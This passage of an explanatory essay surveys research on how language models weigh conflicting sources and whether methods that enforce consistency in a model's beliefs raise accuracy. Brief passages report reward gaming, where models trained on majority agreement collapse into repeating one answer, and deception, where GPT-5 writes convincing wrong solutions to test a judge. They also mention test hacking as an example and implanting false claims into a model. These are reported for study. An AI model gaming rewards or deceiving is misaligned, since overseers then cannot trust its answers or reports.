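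To use this clue, the program must already have identified which answers are mistakes. It can estimate copying and truth together, revising each in turn, but if there are enough copies of a false claim, it may label the claim true and count the agreement as evidence that the sources are reliable. Li and colleagues point out that the method also works poorly when the copied source is accurate. If an encyclopedia is right 99 times in 100, its copiers share few mistakes that would reveal the copying, but they still repeat the remaining error.

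Evidence of copying can also come from outside the claims, such as a record of who reposted whom on a social network, or the dates on which websites changed their figures. In 2015 Dong and colleagues described copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem. Waight and colleagues have since matched state-scripted news to Chinese web pages, which shows that long copied passages can be found on a large scale. Paraphrases are harder to trace, as is a date that a reporter takes from the plaque and uses in a newly written article.

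### Learning which label to believe

Pretraining gives a model no explicit scores for sources, but the model may still learn to trust some more than others. If text in one style usually helps to predict other text, a model could learn to take more from new documents in that style. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with labels that had no prior meaning.

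The researchers started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the names with random aliases, so a training question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents defined the aliases, such as by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag were always consistent with the answers to the questions, and those with the other tag never were.

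In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. When they then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The researchers call the effect small but significant. It appeared across 20 repetitions and was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. In tests of different sizes of Pythia, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew in larger models.

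In the test that asked for names, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, worked even better than definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The first stage may have made the model learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, and much less from those with the unreliable one, in which case it had learned distrust more than trust. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better than the new one, so the order of training matters too.

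A source's good reputation can also spread its errors. In another variation, definitions with the reliable tag were true about 95 per cent of the time, and those with the unreliable tag were false equally often. The model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though the training questions about those same aliases pointed to the correct answers.

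These are toy data, and ordinary documents rarely begin with a label that predicts their reliability so well. In the experiment, a definition counts as reliable if it fits the other training text. If the answers to the questions had been false, the model would have learned in the same way to trust the tag on the false definitions. In this respect, a model in training resembles a truth-discovery program that starts by trusting the majority.

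Real text has less obvious labels, such as tone, spelling and the other claims that appear nearby. In 2023 Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed that models learn truthfulness as a trait of certain kinds of author. On their account, a model can group encyclopedias and scientific journals by their shared features, then produce what such an author would write, even on a new subject. They found that a model's internal states partly predicted whether its answer would be truthful before it wrote anything. In experiments with invented arithmetic, small models carried truthfulness over to new cases only if the truthful authors in the training text were truthful across subjects. This suggests how a model could answer as a wiser person would, as Sutskever proposed, provided it can recognise truthful authors.

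In 2024 Jiahuan Li and colleagues trained models on conflicting claims written in different styles. The models learned faster from formal text and text with fewer spelling mistakes, and favoured it when claims conflicted. This preference was stronger in larger models. The researchers could create or remove a preference by changing which kind of text agreed with most of the training data. Formality is therefore a useful guide when formal text is more accurate, but models that rely on it would favour a well-edited state newspaper as much as a well-edited encyclopedia.

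### What moves a model that reads conflicting documents

A chat assistant that searches the web has to judge sources again when it answers, because the pages it finds may disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that models prefer pages more relevant to the question, claims that match what they already believed, claims that occur more often, and text written by language models. In 2024, Alexander Wan and colleagues found that models relied heavily on relevance and largely ignored signs of quality that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. In training, by contrast, models prefer formal text, so a model may judge style differently when it learns a claim than when it reads one in a search result.

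To isolate the effect of the source, Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events, with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much a model's probability for one version changed when they attributed each table to a source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to private individuals or social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

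Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one government table against social media tables that contradicted it.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two accounts | 34 points | Social media |
| Two tables from the same account | 30 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6 points | Government |

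The models responded strongly to a repeated table from one account, which adds no evidence, and weakly to a single table naming two accounts, which gives two sources. Lewis's reasoning about witnesses implies that they should have done the reverse. In the bridge example, they would probably have given more weight to two copies of one web page than to a sentence naming two independent eyewitnesses.

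Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma 3 model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also instructed it to consider credibility. Together, these cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the model's original preference between sources.

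These results don't measure accuracy, because the people and buildings are invented and neither table is true. A preference for government agencies would help with dates of birth but mislead a reader in a country where the government falsifies records. When "Can't be answered" was an option, most models still chose one of the tables more than half the time. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models that reason before they answer.

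Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured accuracy in *From Evidence to Belief*, though only with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They gave the models questions with different kinds of supporting text. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right on 200 questions from each of two collections.

| Text supplied with the question | Science questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 94% |
| Accurate evidence | 91.5% | 96% |
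| False evidence | 67.5% | 86% |
| Accurate evidence plus half as much false evidence | 90.5% | 95.5% |

GPT-4o lost little accuracy when true and false sentences appeared together. But the true sentences outnumbered the false ones by two to one, so following the majority would have produced a similar result. The model also lost little accuracy when it saw only false evidence, which is more informative because it must have kept using what it had learned in training. The researchers also varied the stated source of evidence that always contained the right answer. A more authoritative source made the models more confident but not always more accurate.

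Models score lower on harder tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered correctly less than half the time when Yang, Liu and colleagues gave it documents that included plausible misinformation. Together, these results suggest that models from 2024 and 2025 handled conflicting sources well when they already knew the answer or the better evidence was more plentiful, and badly when they had to work out that a plausible document was false.

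### Looking for contradictions across Wikipedia

These tests put the conflicting documents side by side, but in a large collection a program first has to find the conflict. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE to find conflicts in English Wikipedia. Given one fact, the system searches for related passages, looks up unfamiliar terms, checks whether similar names refer to the same thing, and uses what it has found to search again. It then scores how likely the fact is to conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

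In the random sample behind the estimate of 3.3 per cent, CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed just over half of them. Extrapolating to the whole encyclopedia, with a margin for sampling error, gives between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradictory facts. The real number may be higher, because nobody checked the facts CLAIRE did not flag. The researchers also report rates of 17.7 per cent for history and 5.6 per cent for mathematics. Every subject rate they mention is well above the overall 3.3 per cent, so these rates are more useful for ranking subjects than for estimating how often articles are wrong.

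These contradictions also affect measurements of accuracy. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims for testing fact-checking programs against Wikipedia. The researchers found that other Wikipedia text contradicts 7.3 per cent of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported. A program that finds the contradicting passage and rejects the claim would lose a mark, even if the passage is right.

On a test set of real contradictions and apparently consistent facts, CLAIRE gave a contradictory fact a higher score than a consistent one about 75 per cent of the time. Its false alarms often came from missing context. It confused people who share a name, compared figures from different years and treated rounded numbers as conflicts. It could also mistake a difference of opinion for a contradiction, as with "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round". CLAIRE used GPT-4o in these tests,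 and a more capable model might avoid many of these mistakes.

Despite these faults, CLAIRE helped people find contradictions in Wikipedia. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour searching one article with CLAIRE and half an hour searching another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7 per cent more contradictions with CLAIRE, which shows the conflicting passages and explains the case for and against a contradiction. Semnani and colleagues leave the correction to people who consult the original sources.

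## Whether removing contradictions from a model's beliefs makes them more accurate

Semnani and colleagues relied on people to correct the contradictions that CLAIRE found in Wikipedia. Hinton proposes that a model can notice where its own beliefs conflict and revise them. Researchers have tried several versions of this since 2022. They usually make a model more consistent, but their effect on accuracy ranges from almost none to large. The largest gains did not come mainly from removing contradictions.

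### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

A model can contradict itself even if none of its sources does. Suppose three authors have views on two claims. Claim p is that the regional exhibition opened in May 1931, and claim q is that the bridge opened on the same day as the exhibition.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
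| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but most accept p, most accept q and most reject "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can arise when people vote separately on three or more claims that conflict only when taken together.

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that this is one reason language models contradict themselves. They simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors who each ranked some of 200 items, as one might rank tennis players by height. Each author's ranking was consistent, but the rankings differed. The simulated authors wrote short texts in an artificial language that could only say which of two items ranked higher. Betz and Richardson trained a separate small model on the texts of each of 120 groups, then hid the comparison in a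 sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to each way of filling the gap.

When most authors held a view on a comparison, the model's probability for that view was close to the share of authors who held it. Some models broke transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C) in as many as one in five of the cases tested. Models tended to break it more often when the group's combined votes also broke it (correlation 0.54).

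Some of these violations may be ordinary uncertainty. In the table, p and q each get two thirds of the authors' votes, and "p and q" gets one third. These shares are consistent as probabilities, since P(p and q) only has to be at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The contradiction appears when a model turns each share into a yes or a no. Betz and Richardson's test is stricter than probability theory. If three claims can't all be true, probability theory allows any three probabilities that add up to no more than 2, but the test counts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as a violation.

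### When a repair makes things worse

Betz and Richardson also give an example from a real model, XLM-RoBERTa, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Reversing any one of these beliefs removes the contradiction, but still leaves at least one false belief, because the true order from north to south is Berlin, Warsaw, Paris.

| Belief reversed | Resulting order, north to south | True beliefs out of three |
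|---|---|---|
| None | No possible order | 1 |
| Paris is north of Warsaw | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris | 2 |
| Warsaw is north of Berlin | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw | 2 |
| Berlin is north of Paris | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin | 0 |

All three repairs make the model consistent, but none makes it fully accurate, and one leaves it with no true beliefs at all.

A model that doesn't know the answer can only choose a repair by how far it trusts each belief. Take three beliefs that can't all be true, and suppose that before the model notices the conflict, each has a probability of 0.9 of being right, independently of the others. Once the model knows that at least one is wrong, the probability that any particular one is right falls to

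(0.9 − 0.9³) ÷ (1 − 0.9³) = 0.63

Each belief is still more likely to be true than false, so reversing one would make the model consistent but, on average, less accurate. It would do better to keep all three and hold them less firmly. But if one of the beliefs started at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the conflict lowers its probability to 0.22, and reversing it clearly improves accuracy. For Hinton's procedure to make beliefs more accurate, the model must therefore sense that something is wrong, and its confidence must be a good guide to which belief is wrong.

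### What the early methods changed

Betz and Richardson tried to remove the contradictions by training each model on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, they prompted the model with 200 sentences that it strongly believed and had it continue each one. The texts it was originally trained on often drew conclusions from earlier sentences, so its own texts did too. Sometimes the model wrote a conclusion it had given a low probability, and training on that sentence raised the probability. This is close to what Hinton describes. Contradictions became much rarer, and extra training on the original texts had no comparable effect. But the simulated world had no true ranking, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

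*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called REFLEX that revises a model's answers without changing the model itself. Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would imply it. It then checks whether the model believes each premise and each inference, searches for further premises that would imply those premises, and adds the negation of every statement. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements per question. Reversing a belief carries a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and violating an inference carries a similar penalty. A standard solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

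In one case, the model denied that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it believed that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle. REFLEX correctly reversed the denial. In another, the model correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it was very confident that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so REFLEX replaced the true belief with a false one.

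*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) goes further and trains the model on the repaired beliefs. The researchers had Meta's Llama 2 7B write about a hundred claims, then write statements that each claim implied or contradicted. The model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. A program then chose the most probable set of true and false labels consistent with all the implications and contradictions, and the result became the training data. The researchers tested the trained model on pairs of similar claims of which only one was true, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States or in Scotland.

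| Method and test | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training, 15 authors who often disagreed and left many views unstated | Violations fell from about 15% to under 4% | Not measured |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank questions | 87.0% to 96.1% of inferences respected | 79.4% to 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA questions | 88.2% to 95.9% | 74.0% to 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz questions | 85.7% to 96.6% | 80.2% to 80.0% |
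| Deductive Closure Training, paired claims | Both claims accepted in 34.4% of pairs, then 19.2% | 63.2% to 73.0% |

REFLEX made the model 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent but hardly changed its accuracy. On the three sets of questions, the model gained about two correct answers out of 339, gained five out of 500 and lost about two out of 784. Kassner and colleagues checked only the final answers, so the hundreds of other beliefs behind each answer might have become more or less accurate. In about 30 per cent of the 50 wrong answers they examined, REFLEX had kept a false belief because the model's confidence in it was too high or there was too little evidence against it.

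Deductive Closure Training appears to do much better, but most of its gain did not depend on the implications or contradictions. When Akyürek and colleagues trained the model only on those of its own original claims that it considered probable, its accuracy on the pairs rose to 72.2 per cent, and it accepted both claims in 20.4 per cent of pairs. Adding statements that contradicted those claims reduced the share of pairs in which it accepted both to 12.0 per cent but left accuracy at 72.0. The consistency check seemed to help on a larger test of single claims, where accuracy was 83.5 per cent with it and 77.5 without it. However, training on the original claims alone gave 80.0, and the results varied by several points between runs.

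Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method must help under two conditions. The model's answers to related questions must usually be right, and seeing a correct related answer must make the right answer to the new question sufficiently more likely. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time and its related answers are right at least 80 per cent of the time, a correct related answer must raise its chance of success to at least 62.5 per cent. The model would then still be right at least half the time (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), even if a wrong related answer always led it astray. The proof leaves out the consistency check, so it shows only how true beliefs can spread to related questions. False beliefs can spread in the same way. When they used their method to insert ten deliberately false claims, the model answered 41.7 per cent of questions about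 the claims' consequences as the claims implied, compared with 0.7 per cent after ordinary training.

These three experiments are dated, since their largest model had 11 billion parameters. The most capable models Smolin and Wilder tested in 2026 were fairly consistent across differently worded requests, but contradictions remain. In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues asked models for a probability before and after showing them evidence. The second answer could differ by as much as 30 per cent on average from what the first implied, and even models that were accurate on the task were inconsistent in this way. Also in 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported that language models with more consistent probabilities tended to make better forecasts. But this is a correlation between systems, and a more capable model may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

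### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe a more successful method, Internal Coherence Maximization, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It starts with a list of unlabeled claims and searches for a set of true and false labels that avoids contradictions and lets the model predict each label from all the others. Each label is easy to predict if the labels follow a pattern the model knows, such as mathematical correctness, but not if they were assigned at random.

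The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The researchers supply simple rules for contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. The rules are needed because a set in which every label is "true" is also very easy to predict.

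With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives eight claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
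4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it still accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T). The value T starts at 10 and shrinks towards 0.01, so the search explores freely at first and becomes stricter later.

Wrong initial labels don't necessarily ruin the search, because it can change them later. Even when the researchers made all eight initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

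Contradictions have little weight in the score. With α at 50, the researchers' usual setting, and natural logarithms, one contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 in the probability of a single label. This is why the search needs a separate step to repair contradictions. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the main reason for the method's success. When they removed the consistency rules, results on *TruthfulQA*, the test of common misconceptions, became only moderately worse. On a task of choosing the better of two chat responses, however, the search nearly always ended up giving every comparison the same label.

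The researchers tested the labels by training Meta's Llama 3.1 models on them and measuring accuracy on new examples. They compared this accuracy with that of models trained on true labels or on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on true labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
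| Is this answer to a *TruthfulQA* question correct? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

People got only about 60 per cent of the blog comparisons right, so their labels would have been a poor guide. The chat responses had no true labels for training, but the method's labels led to 68.0 per cent agreement with a majority of human judges, compared with 65.5 per cent for labels by single annotators. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of their results. They repeated the experiment using a file with the answers removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

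The *TruthfulQA* result is particularly relevant because many people believe false answers to the test's questions. The 70-billion-parameter model must already have contained information that distinguished most of the myths from the facts. It may have learned this from documents that debunk myths, or from copies of the test itself, which had been public since 2021. The researchers could not inspect Llama's training text. Part of their argument against copying is that the pretrained model scored only 60 per cent when asked the questions directly. But their method brings out knowledge that direct questions miss, so the low score doesn't show that the model had never seen the answers.

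The method can also distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every label reversed. In Wen and colleagues' example, a model compares lying with honesty, and hacking a program's tests with writing correct code. Labelling honesty and correct code as the more harmless choices is consistent, but so is labelling lying and test hacking that way. The method favours the first set because of what the model has learned about the word "harmless". Truth-discovery programs use only the pattern of agreement between sources, so they lack this information about meaning.

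The method fails if the model has no suitable concept. The researchers invented a judge who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance. It has the same difficulty with an isolated claim, such as who was first across the bridge.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another model, so they are weaker evidence about truth than the results in the table.

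### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of a method that is given no answers to information already in the pretrained model. On this account, the method selects answers that the model can describe briefly as a group, and a good pretrained model gives short descriptions to answers that fit what it has learned about the world.

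They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the answers with the most efficient code based on the model's probabilities. Answers that follow one rule need few bits, because the early answers make the later ones easy to predict. Wen and colleagues use a closely related score, in which the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

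Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with sauces. Suppose someone has mayonnaise on both their burger and their fries with probability 0.3, and each of four other pairs, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, with probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, although mustard is more common on burgers (0.35) and ketchup on fries (0.35).

The example also shows that the most coherent set of answers can be less accurate on average than answers chosen one at a time, even when the model's probabilities are perfect. Answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the best chance of getting both questions right, 0.3 compared with 0.175. But accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which averages 35 per cent for "mustard" and "ketchup" and 30 per cent for "mayonnaise".

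The main theorem concerns a reader who has N questions with known answers and many more without. The reader chooses the set of answers that best fits the known ones, after subtracting a penalty for long descriptions. Leaving out a small correction, the theorem guarantees that

accuracy ≥ A − √(2L ÷ N) + √(2 ÷ (N × L)) × (H − K)

A is the average accuracy of answers drawn from the source that generates the correct ones, H measures how varied that source's answers are, and K measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the source's. L is log₂(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Only K depends on the choice of model, so the guarantee is strongest for the model whose probabilities are closest to the source's. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because its training data is the largest sample available.

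This conclusion depends on what the data is a sample of. Pretraining reduces a model's distance from what people write, while K measures its distance from the source of correct answers. The two distances are similar if most of the text is true. If every document gave 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, a model trained on them would be close to its documents but far from the truth, and the theorem would offer little protection against the error.

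The guarantee is also numerically weak. It requires L to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If they take 100 bits and L is 1,000, then with 1,000 known answers the formula subtracts about 1.4 and adds back at most 0.14, so the guaranteed accuracy is below zero. Qiu and colleagues stress that the result concerns a worst case and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalising complicated answers. The theorem also requires some known answers, whereas methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization use none. The researchers conjecture, with an informal argument but no proof, that the two cases become equivalent for a suitable number of unlabelled questions.

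They predict failure when the unlabelled questions concentrate on a subject that the training data barely covers. The coherent answers then reflect whatever pattern the model finds, and the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Pushing for coherence too hard can also degrade a model's output. In their experiments, the text sometimes became unnatural after many rounds, and some early runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers.

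Qiu and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, along with wrong solutions meant to convince. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to about five related problems helped the judge predict one another. The researchers suggest that lies fit together less well because a liar has to avoid true statements that would expose the lie.

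They also say that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. Krestnikov's experiments are a counterexample, since a single false rule of algebra made wrong solutions to many problems about as predictable as the right ones. The deceptive solutions in the GPT-5 experiment probably shared no such rule.

### Patterns that are as consistent as the truth

The main objection to all these methods is that truth is not the only pattern that divides claims neatly in two. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made it in 2023 against an earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced the year before. That method looks inside a model for a feature that gives opposite values to a claim and its negation. If p⁺ is the value for the claim and p⁻ the value for the negation, it tries to minimise

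(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two values add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A feature that represents truth can satisfy both conditions, but so can one that represents what most people believe, as the following example shows.

| | "We use only 10% of our brains" | "We use more than 10% of our brains" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
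| Do most people believe it? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula can't tell these features apart, and adding more claims doesn't help as long as popular belief is also consistent.

Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the problem, and their method scored 90.9 per cent on *TruthfulQA*, compared with 63.0 for Contrast-Consistent Search. But popular belief can be predictable too, and a slight difference in how predictable the model finds truth and popular belief is enough to determine every label. If a model gives each label an average probability of 0.90 when the labels follow the truth and 0.92 when they follow popular belief, then over 1,000 claims the second set scores better by a factor of about (0.92 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than three billion, even before the weight α increases the difference.

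Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data with a competing pattern in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 models and pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the text said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a person's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

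A test on political statements was closer to the kind of belief at issue. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness, even when the instructions were to identify the correct statements. The only exceptions were methods that combined the results of many features inside the model.

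Another difficulty is that most claims about ordinary subjects in real collections of text are true. A method that looks for the clearest way to divide the claims may therefore find one unrelated to truth. When Canavan and colleagues trained two methods only on correct mathematics solutions, both became much worse at recognising wrong ones, though training only on wrong solutions did no harm. In a separate test on sequences of computer commands, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. No method that learned from those examples alone had more than a 75 per cent chance of ranking a random malicious sequence above a random safe one.

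The methods were also roughly as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues tried combining many predictors and adding easy questions with known answers. Both helped in some tests, but not reliably.

These tests don't directly refute Wen and colleagues' results. Instead of Internal Coherence Maximization, Canavan and colleagues used a method that needs less computation and had reached similar accuracy in earlier work. It repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. The models also had to judge each statement without reasoning in writing. The researchers list human beliefs as a pattern that could be easier to notice than truth, but they did not test it. The *TruthfulQA* results suggest that a model's labels can follow the truth rather than common false beliefs when the training text has plenty of corrections. There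 is less reason to expect this for false beliefs that few people have corrected.

Some of the methods also benefited from the correct answers in these tests. A feature inside a model doesn't indicate which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that agreed better with those answers. Anyone using such a method on questions without known answers would have to choose the direction another way.

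Qiu and colleagues address the worry that a model's beliefs could be coherent but false. They argue that most conspiracy theories contradict much of the pretraining text and so have low coherence from the start. They accept that it is an open question whether the text is enough to single out the best set of beliefs. They also argue that false ideologies usually become apparent when they conflict with new observations, which a model that works only on its existing beliefs does not have.

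### Training on majority answers

A simpler way to make a model agree with itself is to ask it the same question many times and train it to give its most common answer. This can raise accuracy because, when mistakes are scattered across many different answers, the right answer can still be the most common. Chess models could outplay the players they learned from for the same reason. But when the model's most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake.

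Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time.

| | Before training | After training on majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 60 questions | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 40 questions | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all 100 | 48% | 60% |
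| Agreement with its own majority answer | 64% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points after training, but the model never answers the 40 questions correctly anymore, though it sometimes did before. Its answers to them also no longer vary, which removes a warning that it might be wrong. More rounds of the same training can't bring the right answers back.

In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained models in this way on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority. At first the models improved about as much as models rewarded for correct answers. With longer training, accuracy collapsed, because a model can earn the reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. Early gains like these also need careful interpretation because, as Wen and colleagues point out, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, which several similar studies used, improve on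 popular tests even when the rewards are random.

Qiu and colleagues saw a milder pattern with a method that repeatedly replaces a model's answers based on its other answers. They ran it on 100 school mathematics problems at a time with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds, and accuracy on new problems rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Each run's best round came about halfway through, at 45.9 per cent on average. Most of the improvement had happened by then, though part of the gap between 45.9 and 35.6 is luck, because picking the best of 40 noisy results favours lucky rounds.

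The researchers recommend stopping early, when accuracy starts to fall. The model may keep becoming more consistent after that point, so the developer needs some questions with known answers to detect the drop.

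## What checks outside the text add

An outside check is a test whose result isn't determined by the model's claims or the contents of its texts. For example, a developer can hold back some questions with known answers and test the model on them. Answer keys cover few subjects, so developers also use proof checkers, run programs, search the web and take measurements. These checks differ in how much they depend on existing text, which affects which errors they can catch.

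| Check | What decides the result | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Logic and a set of axioms | Scattered, shared and isolated errors in mathematics, and conflicts with mathematical rules |
| Running a program | How a computer behaves | The same kinds of error in claims about calculations and software, plus out-of-date claims about software |
| Web search | What other people have published | Out-of-date claims and scattered errors, and also shared or isolated errors if someone has published separate evidence |
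| Measurement | The thing measured | All five kinds, if the thing still exists or has left traces |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter how many documents agree with the conclusion. In Krestnikov's experiments, the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c survived training because it was as predictable as the true one. A proof checker would reject it, since with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1 the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.

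On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make speeds in the equations become infinite. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents did not need to observe a fluid. Observing one would not have settled the question, because the theorem is about the equations, and real fluids are made of molecules and never reach infinite speed.

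Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 and Lean accepts a proof that (3 − 5) + 5 = 5. Anyone who meant ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of the wrong claim. Similarly, for Navier–Stokes, the claim that speeds can become infinite with an outside force is different from the claim that they can without one. OpenAI's September proof covers only the case with a force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of the other case in November, as the mathematician Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

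For claims about the world, a proof checker can test the reasoning but not the premises. It would accept an argument that dates the bridge to May 1931 based on the shopkeeper's story and the exhibition's date, but it would also accept one that dates the bridge to 1932 based on the premise that the plaque is correct.

### Learning from programs that run

The output of a program doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this to train a language model on coding problems that the model sets for itself. The model first writes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program and records the output, and the researchers discard programs that fail to run. The same model then has to solve three types of problem.

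| Type of problem | What the model sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that produces it |
| Induction | Some inputs and their outputs | A program that fits them |

Suppose a program removes duplicates from a list and adds up the remaining numbers. It returns 7 for the list 2, 2, 5. If a model predicts 9, it has failed to remove the duplicate 2, and running the program shows that the answer is wrong. If the model has to find an input that produces 7, the list 3, 4 is as good as the original, because the program also returns 7 for it.

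Training rewards the model both for solving problems and for setting useful ones. The model gets no reward for setting a problem it always or never solves, and the most for one it solves only occasionally, so the problems can get harder as the model improves. This gives programming something close to the score in a game of Go. Hinton's proposal lacked such a score for ordinary beliefs. "Zero" means that people wrote none of the training problems, though the model had already learned from a large body of text in pretraining.

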